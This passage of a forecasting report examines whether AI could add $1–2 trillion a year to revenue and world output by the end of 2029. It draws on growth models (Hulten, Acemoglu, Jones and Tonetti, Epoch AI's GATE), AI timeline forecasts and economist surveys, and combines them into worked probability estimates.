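The statistics do miss the free use of chatbots. The survey described earlier valued it at the equivalent of $168 billion a year in the United States, or 0.5% of GDP. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add little more than 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth. Some of that value also replaces free services such as web search, which GDP already left out.

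Economists tested this explanation after productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, when many attributed the slowdown to statistics that missed the value of free internet services. Chad Syverson found in 2017 that the slowdown had reduced US output by at least $2.7 trillion a year, far more than the estimated value of those services. He also found that the slowdown was no larger in countries that relied more on digital technology. Free AI could become more valuable than free search was, but its value is still much too small to hide a boom.

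Falling prices can also distort the figures. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to cut its price for a tax return from $200 to $100, and still prepares 1,000 returns. Its revenue falls from $200,000 to $100,000. If the price index includes the cut, the firm's real output is unchanged, and its productivity rises because it needs fewer hours. If the index omits the cut, output appears to have halved. This is a risk in services, where statisticians often derive output from revenue. But an economy with many unrecorded price cuts would also have weak revenue, and GDP in current dollars grew at a 6.2% rate in the third quarter.

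Errors in measuring the price of AI matter less than they seem to. If statisticians fail to notice that a model sold to a bank has become twice as good, they record too little output at the AI company. They also record too little AI input at the bank, which overstates the bank's value added by the same amount, so GDP is right. The errors don't cancel when the buyer is a household, a government or a foreign customer, or when the purchase counts as investment. Knightley cites bank data in which only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools. That looks low beside ChatGPT's nearly 100 million paying users worldwide, but AI subscriptions would be a small part of consumer spending even if several times as many households paid for them.

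In-house software is a more promising place to look for missing output, since engineers are the heaviest users of AI. Statisticians value the software a company writes for itself mainly by what it costs to produce, so if AI helps the same programmers write 26% more, the accounts may record little of the gain. But even if American companies spend $300 billion a year on such software, a 26% gain would be worth $78 billion, or about a quarter of 1% of GDP.

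Unrecorded reorganisation, the cause of the J-curve's dip, could in principle hide much more productivity growth. To hide one percentage point, companies would have to move 1% of all working time, or about 1.6 million full-time workers, from production to redesigning work. Hiding a second year of such growth would take another 1.6 million. Anthropic and OpenAI sell help with such redesigns, but companies whose managers use AI for 1.5 hours a week are unlikely to be reorganising on that scale. The best sign of hidden investment would be a rise in productivity at the companies that reorganised earliest. That rise has to begin by about 2027 if the gains are to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2029.

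## Using growth models to turn automation into output

Official statistics can't yet show how much AI will add to output by the end of 2029, so economists calculate the gain from assumptions about the work AI will take over. Their estimates range from a gain of less than 1% of GDP over ten years to world growth above 20% a year. They use closely related formulas, and their estimates differ mostly because of a few inputs.

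### The cost-saving rule

The simplest estimate uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When a small improvement makes some kind of work cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about

share of GDP spent on that work × fraction of its cost saved

If bookkeeping takes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, the economy can make what it made before with 0.2% fewer resources, so output can rise by about 0.2%.

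Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work and that automation would pay for itself within ten years on only 23% of that, which left 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early chatbots suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs, which he converted to 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. He then lowered it to about 0.5%, because the experiments had mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI. GDP rises by more than productivity, since companies invest more when they become more productive. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts his range for GDP at 0.7% to 1.6% over the decade.

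The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used the same rule to reach an estimate of 18% over ten years, about 27 times Acemoglu's 0.66%. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), they assumed a 30% gain on cognitive work that makes up about 60% of the economy. Their share of work is 13 times Acemoglu's (60% against 4.6%), while their saving is only twice his (30% against 14.4%). A forecaster who uses the rule should therefore spend most of her effort on estimating the share of work. The usual mistake is to use the share that AI could affect instead of the share it will actually be doing by the forecast date.

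### Rerunning the calculation for 2030

Acemoglu expected AI's share of work to reach 4.6% after ten years, which already looks low. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for 3.75% of a 40-hour week in early 2026. In August, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* listed a survey in which one in five American workers said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. If everyone in the world used AI for 3.75% of their working time and saved 27% of that time, the gain would be 3.75% × 27% × $60 trillion of labour income, or about $0.6 trillion a year. That is too high for today, because workers in poorer countries use AI less and many workers who save time don't use it for other work.

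At the same saving, an extra $1 trillion of world output takes 6.2% of working time, or two and a half hours a week, and $2 trillion takes about five hours. The earlier figure of five to eight hours for $1 trillion was for the United States producing the whole gain alone.

Agents might save more than chatbots did. In the earlier example of a seven-hour task that AI does and a person checks, AI saves 71% of the labour. If the AI costs 20% of the worker's pay for the task, the net saving is 51%. That probably understates the gain to the economy, because part of the 20% is the AI company's profit, which also counts as output.

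| Net saving on labour cost | Work AI must do for $1 trillion of extra output | Work AI must do for $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $6.7 trillion (11% of world pay) | $13.3 trillion (22%) |
| 27% | $3.7 trillion (6%) | $7.4 trillion (12%) |
| 50% | $2.0 trillion (3%) | $4.0 trillion (7%) |

In the last row, AI has to do a little under a fifth of the world's $11 trillion of computer-based work to add $1 trillion, and over a third to add $2 trillion. A 50% saving is realistic only for tasks that come with clear instructions. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, AI saved less than a tenth of the hours, before counting the cost of the AI itself.

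Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. It also assumes that the people whose time AI saves go on to produce something else. When AI makes a large part of the economy very cheap, the gain in output depends on how well an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

### When half of all work is almost free

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and firms then use about 5% more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements. For example, a restaurant whose kitchen becomes a hundred times faster can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry, so the waiters are the bottleneck.

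The standard formula for combining tasks is

*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^*r* + *a*₂*Y*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here *Y* is total output, each *Y*ᵢ is the amount of one task that gets done, and the weights *a* add up to 1. Suppose AI lets the economy do 100 times as much of half its tasks, while the amount of the other half stays the same. With σ at 0.5, *r* is −1, and the formula gives 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 ÷ 1), or 1.98. Output doesn't quite double, whereas a simple average of 100 and 1 would suggest a rise of about 50-fold. Raising the 100 to a million would only bring the formula's answer closer to 2.

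That example leaves out the people who used to do the cheap tasks. If they move to the other half of the tasks, more of the scarce work gets done.

| σ | Output if the displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

When tasks are strong complements, the result depends as much on what happens to displaced workers as on σ. The result is most sensitive to σ between 0.5 and 1, where a modest change in σ multiplies it.

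### How much bottlenecks hold back growth

Charles Jones of Stanford has done the most to bring this argument into the debate over AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, and concludes that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as still expecting that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era."

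Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the limiting case in which AI does all the work that makes up a share *s* of GDP, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. Output is then multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by 18% if σ is 0.3.

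These results hold everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work. If cognitive work is half of all paid work and everyone who did it moved to the other half, the same formula for combining tasks gives a rise of about 48%. Few office workers could become electricians or nurses by 2030, so the actual rise this decade should be closer to 18%.

The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti reason that σ is no higher than the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. A review of the many estimates of that elasticity suggests about 0.3, and more recent work finds 0.4 to 0.7. The history of computers also fits a low σ. Chips have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other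 inputs, that share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation funds research that leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If every machine instead improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. But that path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate at which the American economy has grown, so it could describe the future only if AI departed from its past pattern from now on.

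Their measure of past automation is the weakest part of this work because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over each year. When they halve ChatGPT's rate of automation, the minimum advantage in yearly improvement that they can detect for machines over people in the business sector drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Critics also object to the fixed list of tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30%, partly because automation will come sooner than Jones allows and partly because an economy can change which tasks it needs. A firm short of accountants, for example, may reorganise to need less accounting. Jones and Tonetti treat a new way of doing an old task as a rise in productivity at that task, and report that a version of their model with new products gave similar results. That answers the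 objection for gradual change like that in their data, but it is less convincing for AI that can redesign a whole business at once, which no past machine could do.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the last weak link, which would hold back a runaway acceleration even if AI did 99% of the work. Output could still rise a great deal. With *s* at 99% and σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives output about seven times as high, while the two thresholds require increases of only 0.8% and 1.7%. At the same σ, AI could meet them by making work worth 1.9% or 3.8% of world output free, even if nobody it displaced found another job.

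### Scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote the most useful model for the forecast's dates, presented in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The model combines tasks with σ at 0.5 and includes the time displaced workers need to find new jobs. AI affects only cognitive occupations, so the model has no robots. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task and how often it replaces a worker rather than helping one. Anthropic's own institute published the paper, though Korinek, Jones and colleagues say the views are theirs and attach no probabilities to the results.

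The table shows their three scenarios in dollars, alongside Acemoglu's range. The last column assumes every country gains as much as the United States.

| Estimate | Gain in GDP | United States | Whole world at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.7–1.6% | $0.2–0.5 trillion | $0.8–1.9 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change, 2030 | 1.6% | $0.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
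| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change, 2030 | 8.3% | $2.7 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change, 2030 | 32% | $10.4 trillion | $38 trillion |

The modest scenario nearly reaches the higher output threshold, although it is described as only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. The world will probably gain less than the United States. If other countries gained half as much, the modest scenario would add about $1.2 trillion in 2030 and a little less at the end of 2029, which is close to the lower threshold. If the gains Acemoglu estimates arrived evenly over ten years, about half would have arrived by then, which would fall short of the lower threshold.

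In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so slow growth to date can't rule out the extreme case, but the pace of office automation in 2027 should be able to.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. Putting the median answers into the model gives a GDP gain of about 8%. The public has no special knowledge of these inputs, so the result mainly shows that it expects more from AI than the cautious economists do.

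### Reinvesting what AI produces

None of the calculations so far account for AI's output paying for more AI. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model includes that loop, and its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the model in full.

Each turn of the loop starts with investment, which buys chips and pays for research on better chips and algorithms. Together these set the supply of "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better software. The paper cites findings that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Some of the effective compute trains larger models, and the size of the largest one determines what share of tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers". Their number on each task is the computing assigned to that task divided by the computing needed to match one human worker's output. People and digital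 workers then produce output together with machines, buildings and land, using the same formula with σ below 1. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and new investment, which starts the next turn.

With its default settings, Epoch AI's model has world output growing 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who work with the model, call this far too aggressive and extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's short summary of the project, advises readers to use the model to understand how the loop works and not to take its numbers as forecasts. A more useful result is that growth in the model passes 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks.

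Suppose AI does 30% of labour tasks in unlimited amounts, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.6, the default in GATE. The economy's total labour input rises 2.5-fold if the displaced workers all move to other tasks, and 1.7-fold if none of them do. If labour accounts for 60% of output and the amount of other capital stays the same, output rises by 72% in the first case and 39% in the second. The yearly growth this adds depends on how long the automation takes.

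| σ and the displaced workers | Growth added if automation takes 3 years | Growth added if it takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, all move to other tasks | 20% a year | 3.7% a year |
| 0.6, none move | 12% a year | 2.2% a year |
| 0.3, all move to other tasks | 11% a year | 2.1% a year |
| 0.3, none move | 3% a year | 0.6% a year |

The speed of automation matters more than any other assumption. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, machines start by taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating 30% of the tasks humans do now would take 21 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it would take nine. Doing it in three years would require a rate of almost 12% a year, seven times the historical pace.

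GATE can move this fast because it leaves out most of what slows automation in practice. Its share of automated tasks is the share AI is able to do, so the model has no delay for adoption. It also assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots. *GATE* lists other omissions, including shortages of training data, competition between companies, and the gradual retraining of workers.

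### The dispute over explosive growth

Epoch AI's researchers define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% a year. Economists and AI researchers have disagreed for years about whether AI could cause it. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast that reviewed GATE, the hosts say the 23% figure astonished them. The model's estimate of how much to spend on AI is more damaging evidence against it. According to GATE, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The five largest American cloud companies now spend less than 4% of that amount a year.

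Potlogea and Ho reply that they tried to slow growth in the model. They let companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, made investors unsure whether AI would ever get past 30% of tasks, and stopped displaced workers from changing jobs. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. They add that some AI researchers find the model too conservative, because it leaves out any effect of AI on science outside computing and can't represent software that improves itself rapidly.

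The first reply is partly convincing, but none of the three changes adds a delay in adoption or a need for robots, the omissions that matter most before 2030. The second reply shows only that the model has errors in both directions. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world is probably investing too little, but they grant that investors may see flaws that the model's builders have missed. Investors risk their own money, so their judgment deserves more weight on this question than the model's results, at least over the next few years.

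The strongest theoretical case for explosive growth concerns research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that this is possible, and give a test based on Φ, the percentage by which output eventually rises when research funding rises 1%. Growth keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1, but if Φ is below 1, the feedback dies away and growth settles at a steady rate. They estimate Φ at 0.95 if AI follows the historical pattern and 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as computers, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Φ is above or below 1.

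Even in the second case, the explosion takes decades to arrive. A rough formula for the time until it happens is 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × the starting growth rate). With Φ at 2.06 and growth at 4.2%, that is about 23 years, and in the full simulation it takes 40. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to output per hour by 2030 in all three of their scenarios. They call this estimate a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, but it is still a good reason to leave runaway growth out of a forecast for 2029.

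### What $2 trillion needs and what 10% growth needs

An extra $2 trillion by the end of 2029 would require world growth to rise by about 0.55 percentage points for three years, from about 3% a year to a little over 3.5%. The lower threshold would require half that increase.

Revenue of $2 trillion could bring a larger gain in output. At Amodei's price of 20% of the human cost, AI would have to do work that would cost $10 trillion if people did it. If the net saving were 51%, as in the seven-hour example, and all the displaced workers found equally productive jobs, output would rise by about $5 trillion, or 4%. World growth would then be around 4.4% a year, between the modest and substantial scenarios. Anyone who forecasts $2 trillion of revenue from cheap AI labour should therefore expect either a visible rise in growth or many people out of work.

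Amodei's separate prediction of 10% to 20% growth would require far more automation. To raise growth from 3% to 10%, AI would have to save an extra 7% of world output, or $8.4 trillion, every year. If AI saved a net 50% of the cost of the work it took over, it would have to take over another $16.8 trillion of work each year, more than a quarter of the world's payroll. Even if all $40 trillion of knowledge work could be automated, it would run out in under two and a half years. Automating office work alone could produce a year or two of such growth, as in the extreme scenario, but sustaining it would take robots that can do manual work.

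Growth at that pace also needs far more machines and buildings. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect physical capital such as computers and robots to become the main bottleneck once AI can do every task. In their framework, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run. The share of output that has to go into investment is then

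(capital ÷ output) × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

Jones and Tonetti assume a capital stock of 2.5 times yearly output and depreciation of 5% a year, so an economy growing 3% a year has to invest 20% of its output. Growth of 10% would require investing 37.5%, and growth of 20% would require 62.5%. Chips that keep getting better would lower these shares somewhat, but power stations and factories improve much more slowly. At 10% growth, people would have to consume less than today for the first two years, until the economy had grown enough to make up for the extra investment.

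## Combining the estimates into a dated probability

AI revenue could reach $1 trillion or $2 trillion a year by the end of 2029 in two ways. Sales of existing kinds of products, such as chat subscriptions and coding agents, could keep growing, or transformative capability could arrive and spread fast enough to bring in the money in time. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each and add them, counting any future that fits both only once.

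Every percentage in the following illustrative calculation is an assumption. The evidence limits the reasonable range for each one but doesn't determine its exact value. Readers who disagree with a percentage can replace it and redo the calculation.

### When transformative capability could arrive

Published dates for AI that can do nearly all office work range from 2027 to 2050. The late dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this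 century.

The early dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. The group forecasts when AI will reach three milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the company's human researchers unnecessary too. The third is AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is more demanding than transformative capability.

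The AI Futures Project described its method in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and has moved its dates forward three times since, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) |
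| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all forecasters) |
| November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The last jump followed a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues had given at most a 4% chance that AI would have an effect this large by November.

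The group's record is good. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August they had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

There are three reasons to discount its dates when forecasting revenue. The dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. They concern AI research first, and the group calls its translation from research skill to general ability "very rough." They are also very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the move to shorter dates is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

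In the illustration, transformative capability has a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, which leaves a 60% chance that it arrives later or never. These odds are far below the AI Futures Project's and well above what a median of 2050 suggests. They are a little above those in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034.

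### From arrival to revenue

If transformative capability arrives in mid-2027, 30 months remain before the deadline, compared with 18 months if it arrives in mid-2028 and six months if it arrives in mid-2029. The relevant lag is the time from that arrival until customers would spend $2 trillion a year on AI if sellers could serve them. In the illustration, this lag has a 5% chance of being under six months, a 20% chance of being under 18 months and a 40% chance of being under 30 months.

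Amodei's range of one to two years would make those chances much higher. Astral Codex Ten's estimates would make them lower: a 25% chance that AI takes less than three years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them, and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. But at Amodei's price of 20% of the human cost, AI would need to do only about a quarter of knowledge work to bring in $2 trillion of revenue.

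Sellers also need enough data centers. On the slower of the two building paths estimated earlier, capacity would support about $1.2 trillion of revenue at best, so reaching $2 trillion would require either the faster path or much more revenue per gigawatt. Both are more likely if advanced AI arrives early, because it would attract investors while companies were still ordering capacity for 2029. The rows with earlier arrival dates therefore have a higher chance of enough computing capacity.

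| Transformative capability arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance the lag is short enough | Chance of enough computing | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 40% | 70% | 4.2% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% | 60% | 1.8% |
| 2029 | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Later or never | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 6% |

Without the limit on computing, the total would be 9.5%. Astral Codex Ten's odds give a similar answer. A 25% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2027, multiplied by a roughly 17% chance of a lag under two years, gives about 4% before any limit on computing.

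### Adding the growth of present products

The simplest forecast for the first route extends past growth. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project noted that frontier labs' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass $2 trillion in early 2029. The group gave this method some weight. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* used fivefold to sevenfold growth for the leading company, below its recent tenfold growth, because the forecasters expected a slowdown soon. Growth has slowed more sharply since the summer than they expected.

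The illustration assigns a 30% chance that existing kinds of product will create $2 trillion of demand by the deadline, if there is enough computing to serve it. That would take growth of 74% a year and a successor to coding agents that is about as large as they are, and no such product has appeared yet.

The two routes overlap, because in some futures transformative capability and present products would each bring in $2 trillion without the other. To avoid counting those futures twice, the forecaster calculates, for each arrival date, the chance that at least one route creates enough demand. In the 2027 row, there is a 60% chance that the lag is too long and a 70% chance that present products fall short, so the chance that both routes fail is 42% and the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. The forecaster then multiplies that result by the chance of enough computing, since both routes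 need the same data centers.

| Transformative capability arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance that either route creates $2 trillion of demand | Chance of enough computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 58% | 70% | 6.1% |
| 2028 | 15% | 44% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 2029 | 10% | 34% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Later or never | 60% | 30% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 19% |

The first route alone would give about 15% and the second about 6%. Adding them gives 21%, which is only slightly above the combined estimate because the second route is unlikely. The combined estimate assumes the two kinds of demand are independent once the arrival date is set. If whatever made one succeed always made the other succeed too, the total would be 16%.

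For the $1 trillion threshold, the same calculation gives about 55%. It uses a 60% chance that present products create enough demand, chances of 55%, 35% and 10% that the lag is short enough, and chances of 80% to 90% that there is enough computing power.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Low setting | High setting | Chance of $2 trillion |
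|---|---|---|---|
| Enough computing | Half as likely in every row | 90% in every row | 9% to 33% |
| Demand for present products | 10% | 50% | 10% to 27% |
| Transformative capability by the end of 2029 | 15% | 80%, most of it in 2027 | 14% to 30% |
| Diffusion lag | 20%, 10% and 2% short enough | 85%, 50% and 10% short enough | 17% to 24% |

Computing supply changes the probability most, because both routes depend on it. The ranking depends partly on how wide a range each input gets, but changing the lag has little effect. Someone who accepts Amodei's lag but none of his other views should still put the chance at only about one in four. For $1 trillion, demand for present products matters most. Raising it from 35% to 80% raises the probability from 38% to 69%, while varying the arrival date of transformative capability raises it only from 50% to 65%. The public argument is mostly about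 that date, but someone who expects transformative capability after 2040 should still think $1 trillion of revenue before 2030 is about as likely as not.

### The output threshold

Output can rise by more or less than AI revenue, so the calculation for the output threshold starts from the revenue result and assigns each level of revenue a chance that output reaches the threshold.

| AI revenue at the end of 2029 | Chance | Chance that output is $1 trillion higher | Chance that output is $2 trillion higher |
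|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion or more | 19% | 85% | 65% |
| $1 trillion to $2 trillion | 36% | 60% | 30% |
| Under $1 trillion | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| All cases | 100% | 47% | 25% |

The chances in the top row are below 100% because displaced workers may stay idle or customers may still be in the dip of the J-curve. The chances in the bottom row are above zero because very cheap AI could raise output while earning its sellers little. This is also why an extra $2 trillion of output comes out slightly more likely than $2 trillion of revenue.

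The step from revenue to output is the weakest part of the calculation. Changing the three chances for $1 trillion to 60%, 30% and 10% would lower the answer from 47% to 27%, and changing them to 95%, 80% and 35% would raise it to 63%. Keeping the original chances and using the low and high settings for computing supply moves the answer only between 38% and 53%.

### What economists expect

The largest survey on the same question covered the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete and ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

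Respondents first gave odds for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public 18%.

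The growth forecasts are easy to misquote because the figures labelled 2030 are averages for 2025 to 2029, and those labelled 2050 are averages for 2045 to 2049.

| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
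| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The 3.5% often quoted from this study is therefore the economists' forecast for the late 2040s if AI makes rapid progress by 2030. The abstract's "around 4%" combines the expert groups and also best fits the later period. Every group's middle forecast for this decade is above the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically predict.

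Economists most often said that such capable AI would add so little growth because it would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, lower immigration, and limits on energy, chips and construction. Some thought that rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or a large exit from the workforce. Among the most optimistic fifth of respondents, some expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

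The economists' view is closer to the output threshold than it looks. They expect AI to assist 10.1% of American work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. If AI saves 27% of the labour in those hours, as in the experiments Acemoglu used, and people outside the United States use it half as much, world output would be about $1 trillion higher. In the rapid scenario, five years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy about 4%, or $1.3 trillion, larger. But two of those five years are nearly over, and if growth averaged about 2.3% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 4% over the next three years to bring the five-year average to 3.3%.

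Karger and colleagues also found that the economists' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from differing views on what capable AI does to an economy, rather than on how fast AI will improve. In the output calculation above, too, the step from revenue to output matters more than computing supply.

The survey has several weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers made little difference. Respondents who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had no option to choose. The survey also closed before most of 2026's AI progress.

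That progress has made most forecasters look too cautious about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in the summer. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP by now. This is a reason to trust economists more on the output threshold than on the revenue threshold, although it was not hard to predict that there would be no large effect so early.

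### Common errors

Forecasters often treat different milestones as the same event. "Superhuman AI researcher in 2027" is a forecast about work inside AI companies, and a reader who takes it as the date when offices change ignores the lag between the two. Sarma and colleagues note that how a survey frames a question can also shift estimates for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years.

Another error is to count the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project uses AI revenue growth as one of three ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. A forecaster who uses the group's date for the second route and revenue growth for the first counts part of the revenue record twice and will be too confident.

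Treating linked events as independent can produce larger mistakes. For the chance that AI passes the $2 trillion thresholds for both revenue and output, multiplying 19% by 25% gives about 5%. But the two tend to happen together, and the table for output gives 19% × 65%, or about 12%. Links can also lower the probability, because governments or companies become more likely to slow AI down deliberately as it gets closer to doing all office work. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause.

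Forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome are worth using, but they need correcting for bias. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been about right. Bias is harder to correct in data from inside the companies. Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped up their coding by 1.25 times in one survey and by 4 times in another seven months later. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect the employees to be exaggerating, but argue that a constant exaggeration could not produce such a rise. That argument depends on the exaggeration staying constant while the company prepared to sell shares.

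The AI Futures Project has a different interest, since it campaigns for a pause and early dates help its case. But its December 2025 model hurt that case by moving the median date for full coding automation three to five years later.

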